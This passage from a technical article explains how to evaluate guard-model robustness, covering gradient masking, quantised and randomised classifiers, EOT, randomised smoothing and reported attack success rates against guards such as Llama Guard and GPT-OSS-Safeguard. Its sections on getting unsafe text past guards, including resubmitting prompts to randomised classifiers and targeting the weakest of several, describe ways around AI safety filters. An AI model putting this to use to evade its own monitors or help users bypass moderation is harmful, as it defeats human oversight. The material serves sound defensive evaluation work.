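| SelfDefend | 26.0% | 29.2% |
| SelfGrader | 1.3% | 0% |

The search may have failed because the guards are robust to added text of this kind, or because the search was too weak to find text that would have worked.

For Llama Guard, the second reading is much more plausible, because fewer prompts got past it with the attack than without. An attacker can always leave a prompt unchanged, so the worst case for Llama Guard on these prompts is at least 56.2%, and the 47.1% measured under attack is too low. SelfGrader's zero is also too low, since 1.3% of the original prompts got past it. An evaluator can avoid this error by counting a prompt as a success if either the original or the modified version gets through.

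Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added text loses its influence because the guard receives it inside a much longer prompt containing instructions and policy descriptions. The loss of influence could be a real obstacle for attackers, or it could mean that the search optimised something too different from the guard's actual decision, which a better search could correct.

The case for real robustness is stronger for SelfGrader, because its score combines many number tokens under two separate sets of instructions, so raising the probability of one token may not change the score much. But in the same paper, TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to feedback, got 20% of its prompts past SelfGrader, and another rewriting attack, LLM-Fuzzer, got 5% through. The random search's 0% is therefore not SelfGrader's worst case, though the gap between 0% and 20% doesn't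 measure how weak the random search was, because the rewriting attacks started from different harmful requests.

Discrete text complicates a common check for gradient masking. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack on an image classifier, the evaluator has good reason to suspect that the gradients are masked. On text, both attacks may miss most of the classifier's errors, so a tie between them can mean either that the classifier is robust or that both searches are weak.

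Better searches can greatly lower a guard's measured robustness. In the first version of *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) reported that automatically discovered search algorithms succeeded on up to 40% of held-out harmful queries against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with at most 10% for existing algorithms. The revised version reports 80% and 47.5%. The guard was the same within each comparison, so an evaluator who used only the existing algorithms would have overestimated its robustness.

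## Quantised classifiers

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. Developers usually train a language model with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and may then round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Rounding to 4 bits is coarse because it leaves only 16 possible values. Developers quantise guard models too. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a 4-bit guard model from Meta that takes up 440 MB, about a seventh the size of the original, and runs on a phone.

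A quantised guard may mask its gradients, since rounding created the flat steps of the staircase classifier. Whether it does depends largely on which numbers the developer rounds.

### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Weights are the parameters a network learns in training, and activations are the intermediate results it computes for each input. Some developers round only the weights, and others round both.

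If a neuron multiplies its input by a weight of 0.83, a developer who rounds the weight to the nearest 0.25 changes it to 0.75. Rounding the activation keeps the weight at 0.83 and rounds the neuron's output to the nearest 0.25.

| x | Full precision (0.83x) | Rounded weight (0.75x) | Rounded activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.498 | 0.450 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | 0.515 | 0.465 | 0.50 |
| 0.74 | 0.614 | 0.555 | 0.50 |
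| 0.76 | 0.631 | 0.570 | 0.75 |

The output of the neuron with the rounded weight is still a straight line. Its slope is 0.75 rather than 0.83, and an attack can follow it as easily as before. The output of the neuron with the rounded activation is a step function. It stays at 0.50 until x passes 0.753 and then jumps to 0.75, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

If only the weights of a whole network are rounded, its output is also still a continuous function of the input, because the rounding happened before the input arrived. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models on local hardware, attributes masking in heavily quantised networks to the zero derivative of rounding. This explains masking when activations are rounded, but not when only weights are. Rounding a weight makes the derivative with respect to that weight zero, which hinders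 training but not an attacker, who changes only the input.

Rounded weights can still cause masking indirectly, by changing the size of the signals in the network.

### Binary networks

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied the extreme case, in which every weight is either −1 or 1. They trained two standard image architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

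| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, PGD with 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

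The binary networks looked much more robust than the full-precision ones even though nobody had trained them to resist attacks, so Gupta and Ajanthan checked for gradient masking. They found two signs of it. Giving PGD more steps did not make the attack more successful, and adversarial examples computed on the full-precision network fooled the binary one more often than a direct attack did. A third check, allowing larger perturbations, showed no sign of masking, which they attributed to the random step at the start of PGD.

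They diagnose poor signal propagation, which can arise through either factor of the gradient, the error signal or the Jacobian. Developers normally start training with weights small enough to keep signals roughly the same size from layer to layer. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs of typical size 1 with random signs, the sum has a typical size of 1 when the weights have size 0.1, but 10 when they have size 1. This growth compounds in the next layer unless something scales it back. Large logits then saturate the probabilities, and the error signal vanishes.

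Gupta and Ajanthan reached this diagnosis partly by elimination. Binary networks contain no randomness, which rules out stochastic gradients. They can also learn from scratch, which Gupta and Ajanthan took to rule out shattered gradients. This second inference is sound for binary weights but less sound for binary activations, where training relies on the straight-through estimator, which only approximates the gradient.

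The remedy is temperature scaling, here written as multiplying all logits by a positive number β. The pair proposed two ways to choose it:

- Network Jacobian Scaling looks first at the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how much it stretches signals in different directions. It sets β to 1 divided by their average, so that signals keep their size on average. If the correct class would still have a probability above 0.99, it lowers β further. For a guard with two verdicts and a logit gap of 20, this second rule caps β at about 0.23, since 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 and a gap of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99.
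- Hessian Norm Scaling tries many values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes the loss's second derivatives largest, which means that the gradient responds most to small changes in the input. If β is near 0 or very large, these derivatives vanish, so the best value lies in between. For a two-verdict classifier whose logit gap is linear in the input, the best scaled gap works out at 2.4. With an original gap of 20, β would be 0.12 and the scaled confidence 0.92.

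With either choice, accuracy on the ResNet-18 with binary weights fell from 26.98% to 0.00%. The VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, which had seemed the most robust network, fell from 78.01% to 0.02% or less. All five architectures with binary weights fell to 0.00% on CIFAR-10, and none kept more than 3% accuracy on a harder dataset with 100 classes. The apparent robustness was almost entirely due to gradient masking. The attack's success on networks with binary activations also suggests that their straight-through gradients were already usable but too small.

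Rescaling had little effect on attacks against adversarially trained binary networks. One network's accuracy was 41.34% under PGD and about 40.7% under the rescaled attacks, so it kept most of the robustness it had gained from adversarial training. A fixed β of 0.1 weakened the attack on these networks, leaving accuracy at 54.22%, probably because with ten classes a small β spreads the attack over all the wrong classes instead of focusing it on the most promising one. A guard with two verdicts has only one wrong class, so β can't change the direction of its exact gradient.

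### Why other experiments disagreed

In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) found masking only when they quantised activations. They trained 1- to 4-bit networks and attacked them with BIM, which is closely related to PGD, and with two gradient-free attacks, SPSA (based on simultaneous perturbation) and ZOO (based on finite differences). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

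| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 73% |

Binary weights alone gave no apparent robustness, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan reported 27% accuracy under attack. Binary activations did give apparent robustness, since accuracy was 66% under BIM but 16% under SPSA with the same limit on the size of the change.

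In the 4-bit column, the gradient attack worked because it used the straight-through estimator, while ZOO, a gradient-free attack, failed. This is the reverse of the usual pattern. Bernhard and colleagues explain that ZOO's tiny input changes either leave every activation in its rounding interval, which gives an estimated slope of zero, or push one across a boundary, which gives an enormous slope. SPSA's estimates handle these jumps better. An evaluator who believed that gradient-free attacks are immune to masking, and so tested this network with ZOO alone, would have reported 73% accuracy under attack for a network that keeps almost none.

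The results on binary weights conflict less than they seem to. Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary, while Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers in full precision. A full-precision last layer can keep the logits at a moderate size. Gupta and Ajanthan's tests on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, fit this explanation. In those tests they followed common practice, leaving the first and last layers in full precision and adding scaling factors in between. They saw no masking, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely. But the two teams also trained their binary weights by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last layer.

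The choice of activation function also matters. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, re-implemented a published defence that passes activations through tanh, which flattens out for large positive or negative inputs, and then rounds them to 2 bits. They compared it with ReLU6, which sets negative values to 0, caps values at 6 and leaves the rest unchanged. All three networks were trained on PGD examples.

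| Network | No attack | Direct PGD | Transfer from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

A transfer attack uses less information about the target than a direct attack, so it should do worse, as it did on the full-precision and ReLU6 networks. On the tanh network, it did better by more than nine points. Both 2-bit networks used equally coarse rounding, so Lin and colleagues attribute the masking mainly to tanh. The slope of tanh at an input of 3 is only about 0.01, and a gradient shrinks quickly as it passes through several layers with slopes that small. This is the same saturation effect that occurs at the classifier's output, but here it occurs inside the network.

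Lin and colleagues also found that ordinary activation quantisation can make a network less robust. Under a one-step attack, a full-precision network kept 39.3% accuracy, a 5-bit version 30.2% and a 4-bit version 19.0%, although the 5-bit version was as accurate as the full-precision network without an attack. Rounding erases very small disturbances, but disturbances grow from layer to layer, and rounding amplifies those large enough to push activations into the wrong interval. Their remedy limits this growth during training. One network trained this way kept 53% accuracy under a one-step attack but only 4% under PGD with the same permitted change, so most of its apparent robustness was again due to the weakness of the first attack.

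Claims that quantisation makes networks robust or fragile mean little without details of the bit width, the layers left unquantised, the activation function and the attack.

### Guard models in 8 and 4 bits

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) describes rounding the weights of an already trained model as the most widely adopted approach to quantising language models. A classifier with rounded weights is still a continuous function of its token vectors, so the rounding does not make its output change in steps.

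A 4-bit guard's weights are also much closer to the originals than binary weights would be. In the 4-bit format that Agnihotri and colleagues used, each group of 128 weights has its own scale. If the weights in a group run from −0.08 to 0.07, the 16 available values lie 0.01 apart, whereas a binary network would turn every weight into −1 or 1. The format also leaves the last layer, which computes the logits, unrounded. In these respects a 4-bit guard resembles the networks in which Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking. The usual saturation remains possible, so an evaluator still has to check the logit gaps.

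Some systems also round activations, often to 8 bits. This gives 256 levels, with far finer steps than in the 1-bit and 2-bit experiments, so a straight-through gradient should work well for attacks. The closest direct test is on small classifiers of brain signals. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked networks that use EEG recordings to infer which movement a person is imagining. Under PGD, the full-precision network kept 22.83% accuracy, and two 8-bit versions kept 22.57% and 22.52%. Attacks transferred from the full-precision network left the 8-bit versions with 22.78% and 22.70%. The gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.998. The transferred attacks were slightly weaker than the direct ones, whereas they should have been stronger if rounding had masked the gradients.

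Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a quantised guard model. Fedorov and colleagues report that their 4-bit guard moderates about as well as the larger version or better, but moderation scores don't measure gradients. One piece of indirect evidence comes from GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a guard that the search algorithms in *Claudini* often defeated. Keras, a machine-learning library, offers a copy of this guard whose weights it describes as "de-quantized from MXFP4", a 4-bit format. Weights from a 4-bit format evidently didn't stop a good search, although the result doesn't show whether they slowed it down.

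### Copies that supply the gradient

A more practical obstacle is that the software that runs 4-bit models quickly often has no backward pass, so an evaluator can't compute the gradient with it even though the gradient exists. Agnihotri and colleagues had this problem with a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot. They converted the rounded weights back to 16-bit numbers, checked that every value matched the 4-bit model's bit for bit, and computed ordinary gradients on this dequantised copy. They scored all results on the real 4-bit model.

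For the neuron above, the dequantised copy has the weight 0.75, stored in a larger format, while the full-precision original has 0.83. The copy therefore gives the gradient of the compressed model. *When PTQ Calibration Helps or Hurts* (2026), a study of models that turn text into vectors, supports the method. It compared simulated 4-bit weights with the exported codes for about 187 million weights in two models and found no mismatch. Identical weights don't guarantee identical outputs, though, because the fast software may round intermediate results differently. When Rehman and Shafique ran their 8-bit networks on a real device, only 95% to 98% of the predictions agreed with the simulation, which is the reason to score on the real model.

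Agnihotri and colleagues used their copy to search for text that would make the 4-bit chatbot comply with harmful requests while the 16-bit original refused. On requests outside the training set, the share of 4-bit responses without a typical refusal phrase rose from 46.24% to 80.05%, so the copy's gradient helped to steer the real model. But much of the effect was superficial, since the share of responses that a judge model rated as fulfilling the request rose only from 44.13% to 46.24%.

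An evaluator might be able to compute the attack on the full-precision original instead of the copy. Huang and colleagues claim that attacks computed on a full-precision model are often more successful against quantised targets than against unquantised ones. However, the work they cite for transfer attacks, *Quantization Aware Attack: Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks by Model Quantization*, judging by its title, seems to quantise the model on which the attack is computed, which is nearly the reverse of the setup they describe.

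The experiments above don't support the claim as a general rule. In Rehman and Shafique's tests, attacks generated on the full-precision network reduced 8-bit networks to almost exactly the same accuracy as the full-precision network itself. Lin and colleagues' transfer attack left the 2-bit networks four to six points less accurate than the full-precision one. But the 2-bit networks were less accurate to begin with, and the attack lowered their accuracy by only about two points more than it lowered the full-precision network's. Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between full-precision and 1- to 4-bit networks, because rounding can erase the small change that fooled the original network and the two networks' gradients point in different directions.

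Transfer attacks beat direct attacks only on targets with masked gradients, such as the binary and tanh networks, which makes them a useful check for masking. At 4 bits, however, a failed transfer is weak evidence that a guard is robust. Agnihotri and colleagues found text that had opposite effects on the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the chatbot. In a sample of 64 requests, the 4-bit model opened with agreement 37 times, up from 2, while the 16-bit model opened with a refusal 33 times, up from 14. They had designed the search to make the two models respond differently, so the result shows that such inputs exist but doesn't show that they are common.

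A developer can also try to stop attacks from transferring between models quantised to different bit widths. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes a defence for image networks that perturbs gradients during training so that an attack can't find a consistent direction across bit widths. Given the ICLR 2018 case study, such a defence needs testing with attacks that don't depend on those gradients.

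### Damage from compression

Compression can change a classifier's errors while leaving its gradients equally useful. Suppose the neuron's output is a guard's score and the guard blocks every response that scores above 0.5. In full precision it blocks every x above 0.60, and with the rounded weight it blocks every x above 0.67. An unsafe response at x = 0.62 now gets through without any attack. This is a real loss of accuracy that a better attack would not remove.

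The size of such losses is hard to predict from the number of bits. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) recommends one 8-bit method broadly for medical language models but reports that 4-bit versions lost up to 28.3% on a medical safety benchmark. The model that best kept its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions had the largest loss in safety. Results can also differ between methods that use the same number of bits. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), a Llama model compressed to 4 bits scored 49.0 on questions about illegal activities with one method and 64.5 with another.

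Huang and colleagues argue that quantisation weakens safety, but their test results are mixed. When models were quantised from full precision to 4 bits, resistance to jailbreaks rose by ten points in two small chatbots, fell by ten in one and stayed the same in two others. All the figures are multiples of ten, which suggests that they used few test prompts. These studies tested chatbots, so applying their results to guards is an inference.

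Severe damage to a model can look like robustness. Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of one network's weights, another form of compression. The network kept 24.01% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the intact network's 22.83%. But it scored only 25.96% without an attack, close to guessing among four classes, so the attack had little accuracy left to remove. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports a similar case in a chatbot, Gemma-7B. Four quantisation methods left its share of safe answers within a percentage point of the original 92.9%. A fifth, SmoothQuant, cut unsafe answers from 6.9% to zero, but 99.8% of the resulting answers were invalid.

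An evaluator can separate compression damage from gradient masking by measuring the compressed guard before and after several attacks. In an invented example, a full-precision guard catches 90 of 100 unsafe responses and its 4-bit version catches 80. The net loss of ten is compression damage. The 4-bit version then catches 60 under a direct attack, but only 35 under attacks computed on the full-precision original. The direct attack therefore overstated the compressed guard's adversarial accuracy by at least 25 points. Masking or a poor search could explain that gap. If the 4-bit version also catches only 35 when the direct attack is computed on a dequantised copy with rescaled logits, saturation is the likely cause.

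## Randomised classifiers

Unlike a quantised guard, a randomised classifier may give different verdicts on the same text, because it makes a random choice on each run. Its gradient changes with that choice.

### Where randomness enters screening

One way to randomise a classifier is to make several copies of a response, change each copy at random, classify them all and use the majority result. *CluCERT* (2025) changes the copies by masking some words and replacing them with words of similar meaning.

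The verdict itself can be random if the software samples "safe" or "unsafe" from the guard's probabilities instead of applying a threshold. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues used Llama 2, a general-purpose chatbot, to filter harmful prompts. Its answers varied from run to run, so the researchers used 60,000 samples to estimate its accuracy to within one percentage point.

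A system can also keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each text. The usual argument for randomness is that attackers can't tailor an input to a classifier they can't predict. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) applied this idea to spam filtering and intrusion detection, with random choices in both training and use, and reported that robustness improved.

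An evaluator with the weights can remove some of this randomness exactly. If the guard samples its verdict, the logits contain the probability of each word, so an attack can use the logit gap as before. If the system picks among three guards, the evaluator can compute all three gradients and average them. Random edits are harder to handle because there are too many possibilities to compute. If each of 500 words can be masked or kept, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible copies, so the evaluator can only use a sample.

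### The gradient of an average

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the classifier's average loss over its random choices. If t is a random edit, f the classifier and L the loss, then

∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

where E means the average over all edits and t₁ to tₘ are m random draws. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the averaged gradient.

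The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients because an average is a weighted sum. Suppose a defence applies edit A 70% of the time and edit B 30%. The average loss is 0.7 L_A + 0.3 L_B, and its slope is 0.7 times the slope under A plus 0.3 times the slope under B. If those slopes are −2 and +1, the average slope is −1.1, so an attack that sampled only B would move the input in the wrong direction.

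Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a defence's random edits, only works if the probability of each edit doesn't depend on the input. When a defence randomly replaces words with similar ones, the available replacements depend on the words in the text, so changing a word also changes the probability of each edit. EOT's averaged gradient leaves out that effect.

EOT also works only if the loss has no jumps. The staircase classifier from earlier rounds x up to the next tenth. If a defence first adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to x, the average score is exactly x + 0.05, which has a slope of 1. But each draw has a slope of zero, so EOT returns zero however many draws it averages. The attacker also needs BPDA, which gives every draw a slope of 1.

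### How many draws an attack needs

Suppose the true slope along one coordinate is 0.1, and the slopes from single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging m draws reduces the standard error to 1/√m. For the slope to equal two standard errors, 0.1 = 2/√m, so m = 400. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, and if the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of getting the sign right is as follows:

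| Draws | Standard error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% |

A 100-step attack with 400 draws per step needs 40,000 gradients for one input. If the slope were half as large, the attack would need four times as many. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluations typically use about 10 to 30 draws.

An attack can also average over its steps. With one draw per step, it gets the sign right 54% of the time. Over 1,000 small steps, about 540 go in the right direction and 460 in the wrong one, a net gain of 80 steps.

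Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that this is often enough. They took five image defences that earlier attacks had broken with EOT and attacked them without it, using different step counts and step sizes. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradients per image gave 100% success, whereas the earlier attack had used 30,000. (Another of the five was stochastic activation pruning. Gao and colleagues reused the official attack code, which for this defence had once contained the averaging bug described earlier, so that result may be unreliable.)

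EOT did help when the noise was heavy. Against a photo classifier that added strong Gaussian noise to each image, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. Both attacks used 1,000 gradients.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports that the effectiveness of random defences correlates strongly with the variance of their input gradients. This fits the view that much of these defences' apparent strength comes from noisy gradients, though a correlation can't rule out other explanations.

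Randomness also makes gradient-free attacks less effective. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found randomised defences quite resistant to attacks that use only scores or verdicts, and attributed this to random answers making the estimated directions unreliable. For example, suppose a score has a true slope of 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an evaluator estimates the slope from two queries, 0.01 either side of the input, the error has a standard deviation of about 7. The evaluator would need to average about 200 such pairs to reduce the standard error to half the true slope. If a gradient attack and a score-based attack both fail on a randomised guard, the same noise may have caused both failures. An evaluator who controls the random seed can use the same seed for both queries, which usually cancels much of the noise.

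### The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

Ensemble Everything Everywhere is an image defence that combines randomness with an unusual voting rule. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them into one network. It then takes predictions from several of the network's layers and combines them with an operation called CrossMax, which rescales the predictions and uses the third-highest score for each class. This is meant to prevent a few very confident layers from deciding the outcome.

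The developers of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence tested it with AutoAttack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes AutoAttack as a benchmark for deterministic defences and found it ineffective against random ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and one random. The surface was full of tall spikes, and an attack that climbs the loss would get stuck on them.

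They then used the same random choices in every run. The surface became much smoother, which showed that the randomness had caused most of the spikes, but a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over many random draws also made the surface usable on a large scale, though small spikes remained.

They built their attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

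| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Randomness accounted for only part of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10. Replacing CrossMax removed 21 points, and adding EOT removed another five. The five-point drop probably understates the effect of averaging, because the 500-step attack already averaged over its steps and the last stage raised the number of draws to as many as 100. Each figure comes from 100 images, so small differences mean little. The large overall drop is more reliable, although an earlier version of the evaluation exaggerated it because a bug let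 the attack exceed the defence's stated limit on the size of changes.

### What the randomness contributes

A successful attack on a randomised defence doesn't show whether the randomness made it more robust. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested the effect of randomness by fixing the random seed in three image defences and running PGD on the fixed and randomised versions. For one defence, the two versions gave nearly identical results. For another, which classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the results converged once the vote used about five copies.

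The result for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, was less clear. Adversarial accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns in alternation. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic clean-up. The experiment doesn't show whether the other 21 points are real robustness from unpredictable noise or masking that a fixed pattern removes.

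Gao and colleagues argue that random preprocessing seems to add robustness partly because it adds errors. Their theoretical example has two classes of inputs, each a single number, centred on +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier uses the sign of the number. The defence adds a random amount with a mean of 1. If that amount also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give:

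| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Correct verdicts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random amount added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained on randomised inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues use the last column as their measure of robustness. The random defence looks better than no defence by that measure, but it gives fewer correct verdicts with or without an attack. Retraining and voting recover the lost accuracy but remove the apparent gain in robustness. Gao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in real photo classifiers, where attacks became more successful as training made the classifiers better at handling the defence's random changes.

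The example covers one kind of preprocessing, so it doesn't prove that randomness never helps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) makes the weaker claim that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it has a principled role in the design.

### Repeated tries

Randomness also gives an attacker a reason to send the same text again. If a classifier misses an unsafe text with probability q on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass in N tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 5%:

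| Tries | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

An attacker can try to get a text past a randomised classifier by resubmitting it unchanged, without needing a gradient or a score. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. In their experiment on small photographs, a classifier that drew fresh noise for each prediction became less accurate as the number of tries rose, even when it took a vote over 100 noisy copies. The version with a fixed seed kept the same accuracy.

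A classifier with a fixed seed still misses some unsafe texts, and it misses the same ones every time. If 100 unsafe texts each have a 5% chance of being missed, it would miss about five, and an attacker who found one of them could reuse it indefinitely. With fresh randomness on each try, about 64 of the 100 would pass at least once in 20 tries.

Taking a majority vote over several draws makes misses rarer when most draws are right. With three independent draws and a 5% chance of a miss on each, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 20 tries passes falls to 14%. But if 60% of draws miss a text, voting makes it more likely to get through. As the number of voters grows, nearly every text is either always blocked or always passed, so the classifier is effectively deterministic.

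Choosing a classifier at random is especially weak against repeated attempts. If a system picks one of three classifiers each time and only one of them misses a harmful text, that text passes a third of the time, and almost certainly at least once in 20 tries. A persistent attacker therefore only has to beat the weakest classifier. Running all three and blocking the text if any of them flags it would stop this attack, but it would take three times the compute and block more harmless responses.

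The formula overstates the chance of success when tries aren't independent. If the system stores its verdict on a text, or derives the random seed from the text, then 20 identical tries are no more likely to succeed than one. If the seed comes from the text, though, any edit produces a new random draw. A system that suspends an account after three blocked responses limits that account to three tries, or a 14% chance of success.

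Texts also differ in how likely the classifier is to miss them. An average miss rate of 5% could mean that every text passes 5% of the time, or that one text in ten passes half the time and the rest never do. After 20 tries, 64% of texts would have passed at least once in the first case and 10% in the second. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the effect of repeated tries from the average alone and has to run each text many times.

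When an output classifier checks a chatbot's responses, repeating a prompt usually produces a new response for it to judge. Making the classifier deterministic by fixing its seed therefore doesn't stop an attacker who repeats the prompt.

Repetition can also lead evaluators to overstate an attack's success. If an attack checks the verdict after each of 100 steps and stops at the first pass, a text that the classifier misses 5% of the time will almost certainly count as a success, even if the attack leaves it unchanged. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* recommends that attackers maximise the expected loss instead of looking for inputs that the classifier gets wrong once. For the same reason, evaluators should score the final texts on new random draws and state how many tries they allow.

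### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to prove that a verdict can't change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when the input carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With two classes, if f returns "unsafe" on a share p of noisy copies and p is above one half, g keeps that verdict for every change shorter than

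R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof assumes the worst classifier consistent with the observed share. Changing the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "unsafe", the one whose share falls furthest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share falls to Φ(1.28 − |δ|/σ), which reaches one half when |δ| = 0.64, so every such classifier's share stays above one half for smaller shifts.

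This argument uses no attack or gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate its result. A certificate covers every change within R, including those no existing attack would find.

The developer has to estimate p from samples, which takes many runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even when every copy gets the same verdict, 100 copies support a radius of only 1.5σ, and 100,000 copies support about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of verdicts as correct and stable against changes of length up to 0.5, and accuracy on unaltered images was 67%.

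Everyday predictions can use far fewer copies, but then the classifier sometimes abstains because the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of photographs. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter inputs to make the vote close and force abstentions, so an output filter would have to block any output on which it abstains.

The guarantee requires fresh noise for each prediction. Lucas and colleagues note that fixing the seed invalidates it, since an attacker who knows the noise can tailor an input to it. But with fresh noise, an attacker can again succeed by trying repeatedly. If each prediction has a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong class, the most that Cohen and colleagues allow, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

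### What a certificate covers for text

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, because adding a little noise to a token doesn't produce another token. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls this a basic obstacle to smoothing language. A developer could add noise to the token vectors instead, but, as noted earlier, robustness to small changes in a token's vector doesn't guarantee robustness to word swaps. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that produce text, but certifies robustness only to changes in an input image.

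Random masking can guarantee that a guard's majority verdict will survive a certain number of word replacements. Suppose a response has 100 words, and the guard judges many copies that each show ten randomly chosen words and hide the rest. If an attacker replaces four words, 65% of the copies show none of them, so at most 35% of the verdicts can change. If the guard called 90% of the original copies unsafe, it will still call at least 55% unsafe, which is a majority. With five replaced words, 42% of the verdicts could change, which could leave only 48% unsafe, so the majority is no longer guaranteed.

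Getting to 90% is the hard part, because a guard would have to recognise a dangerous response from ten scattered words. Showing the guard more words makes that easier, but each replaced word then appears in more copies, so the certificate covers fewer changes.

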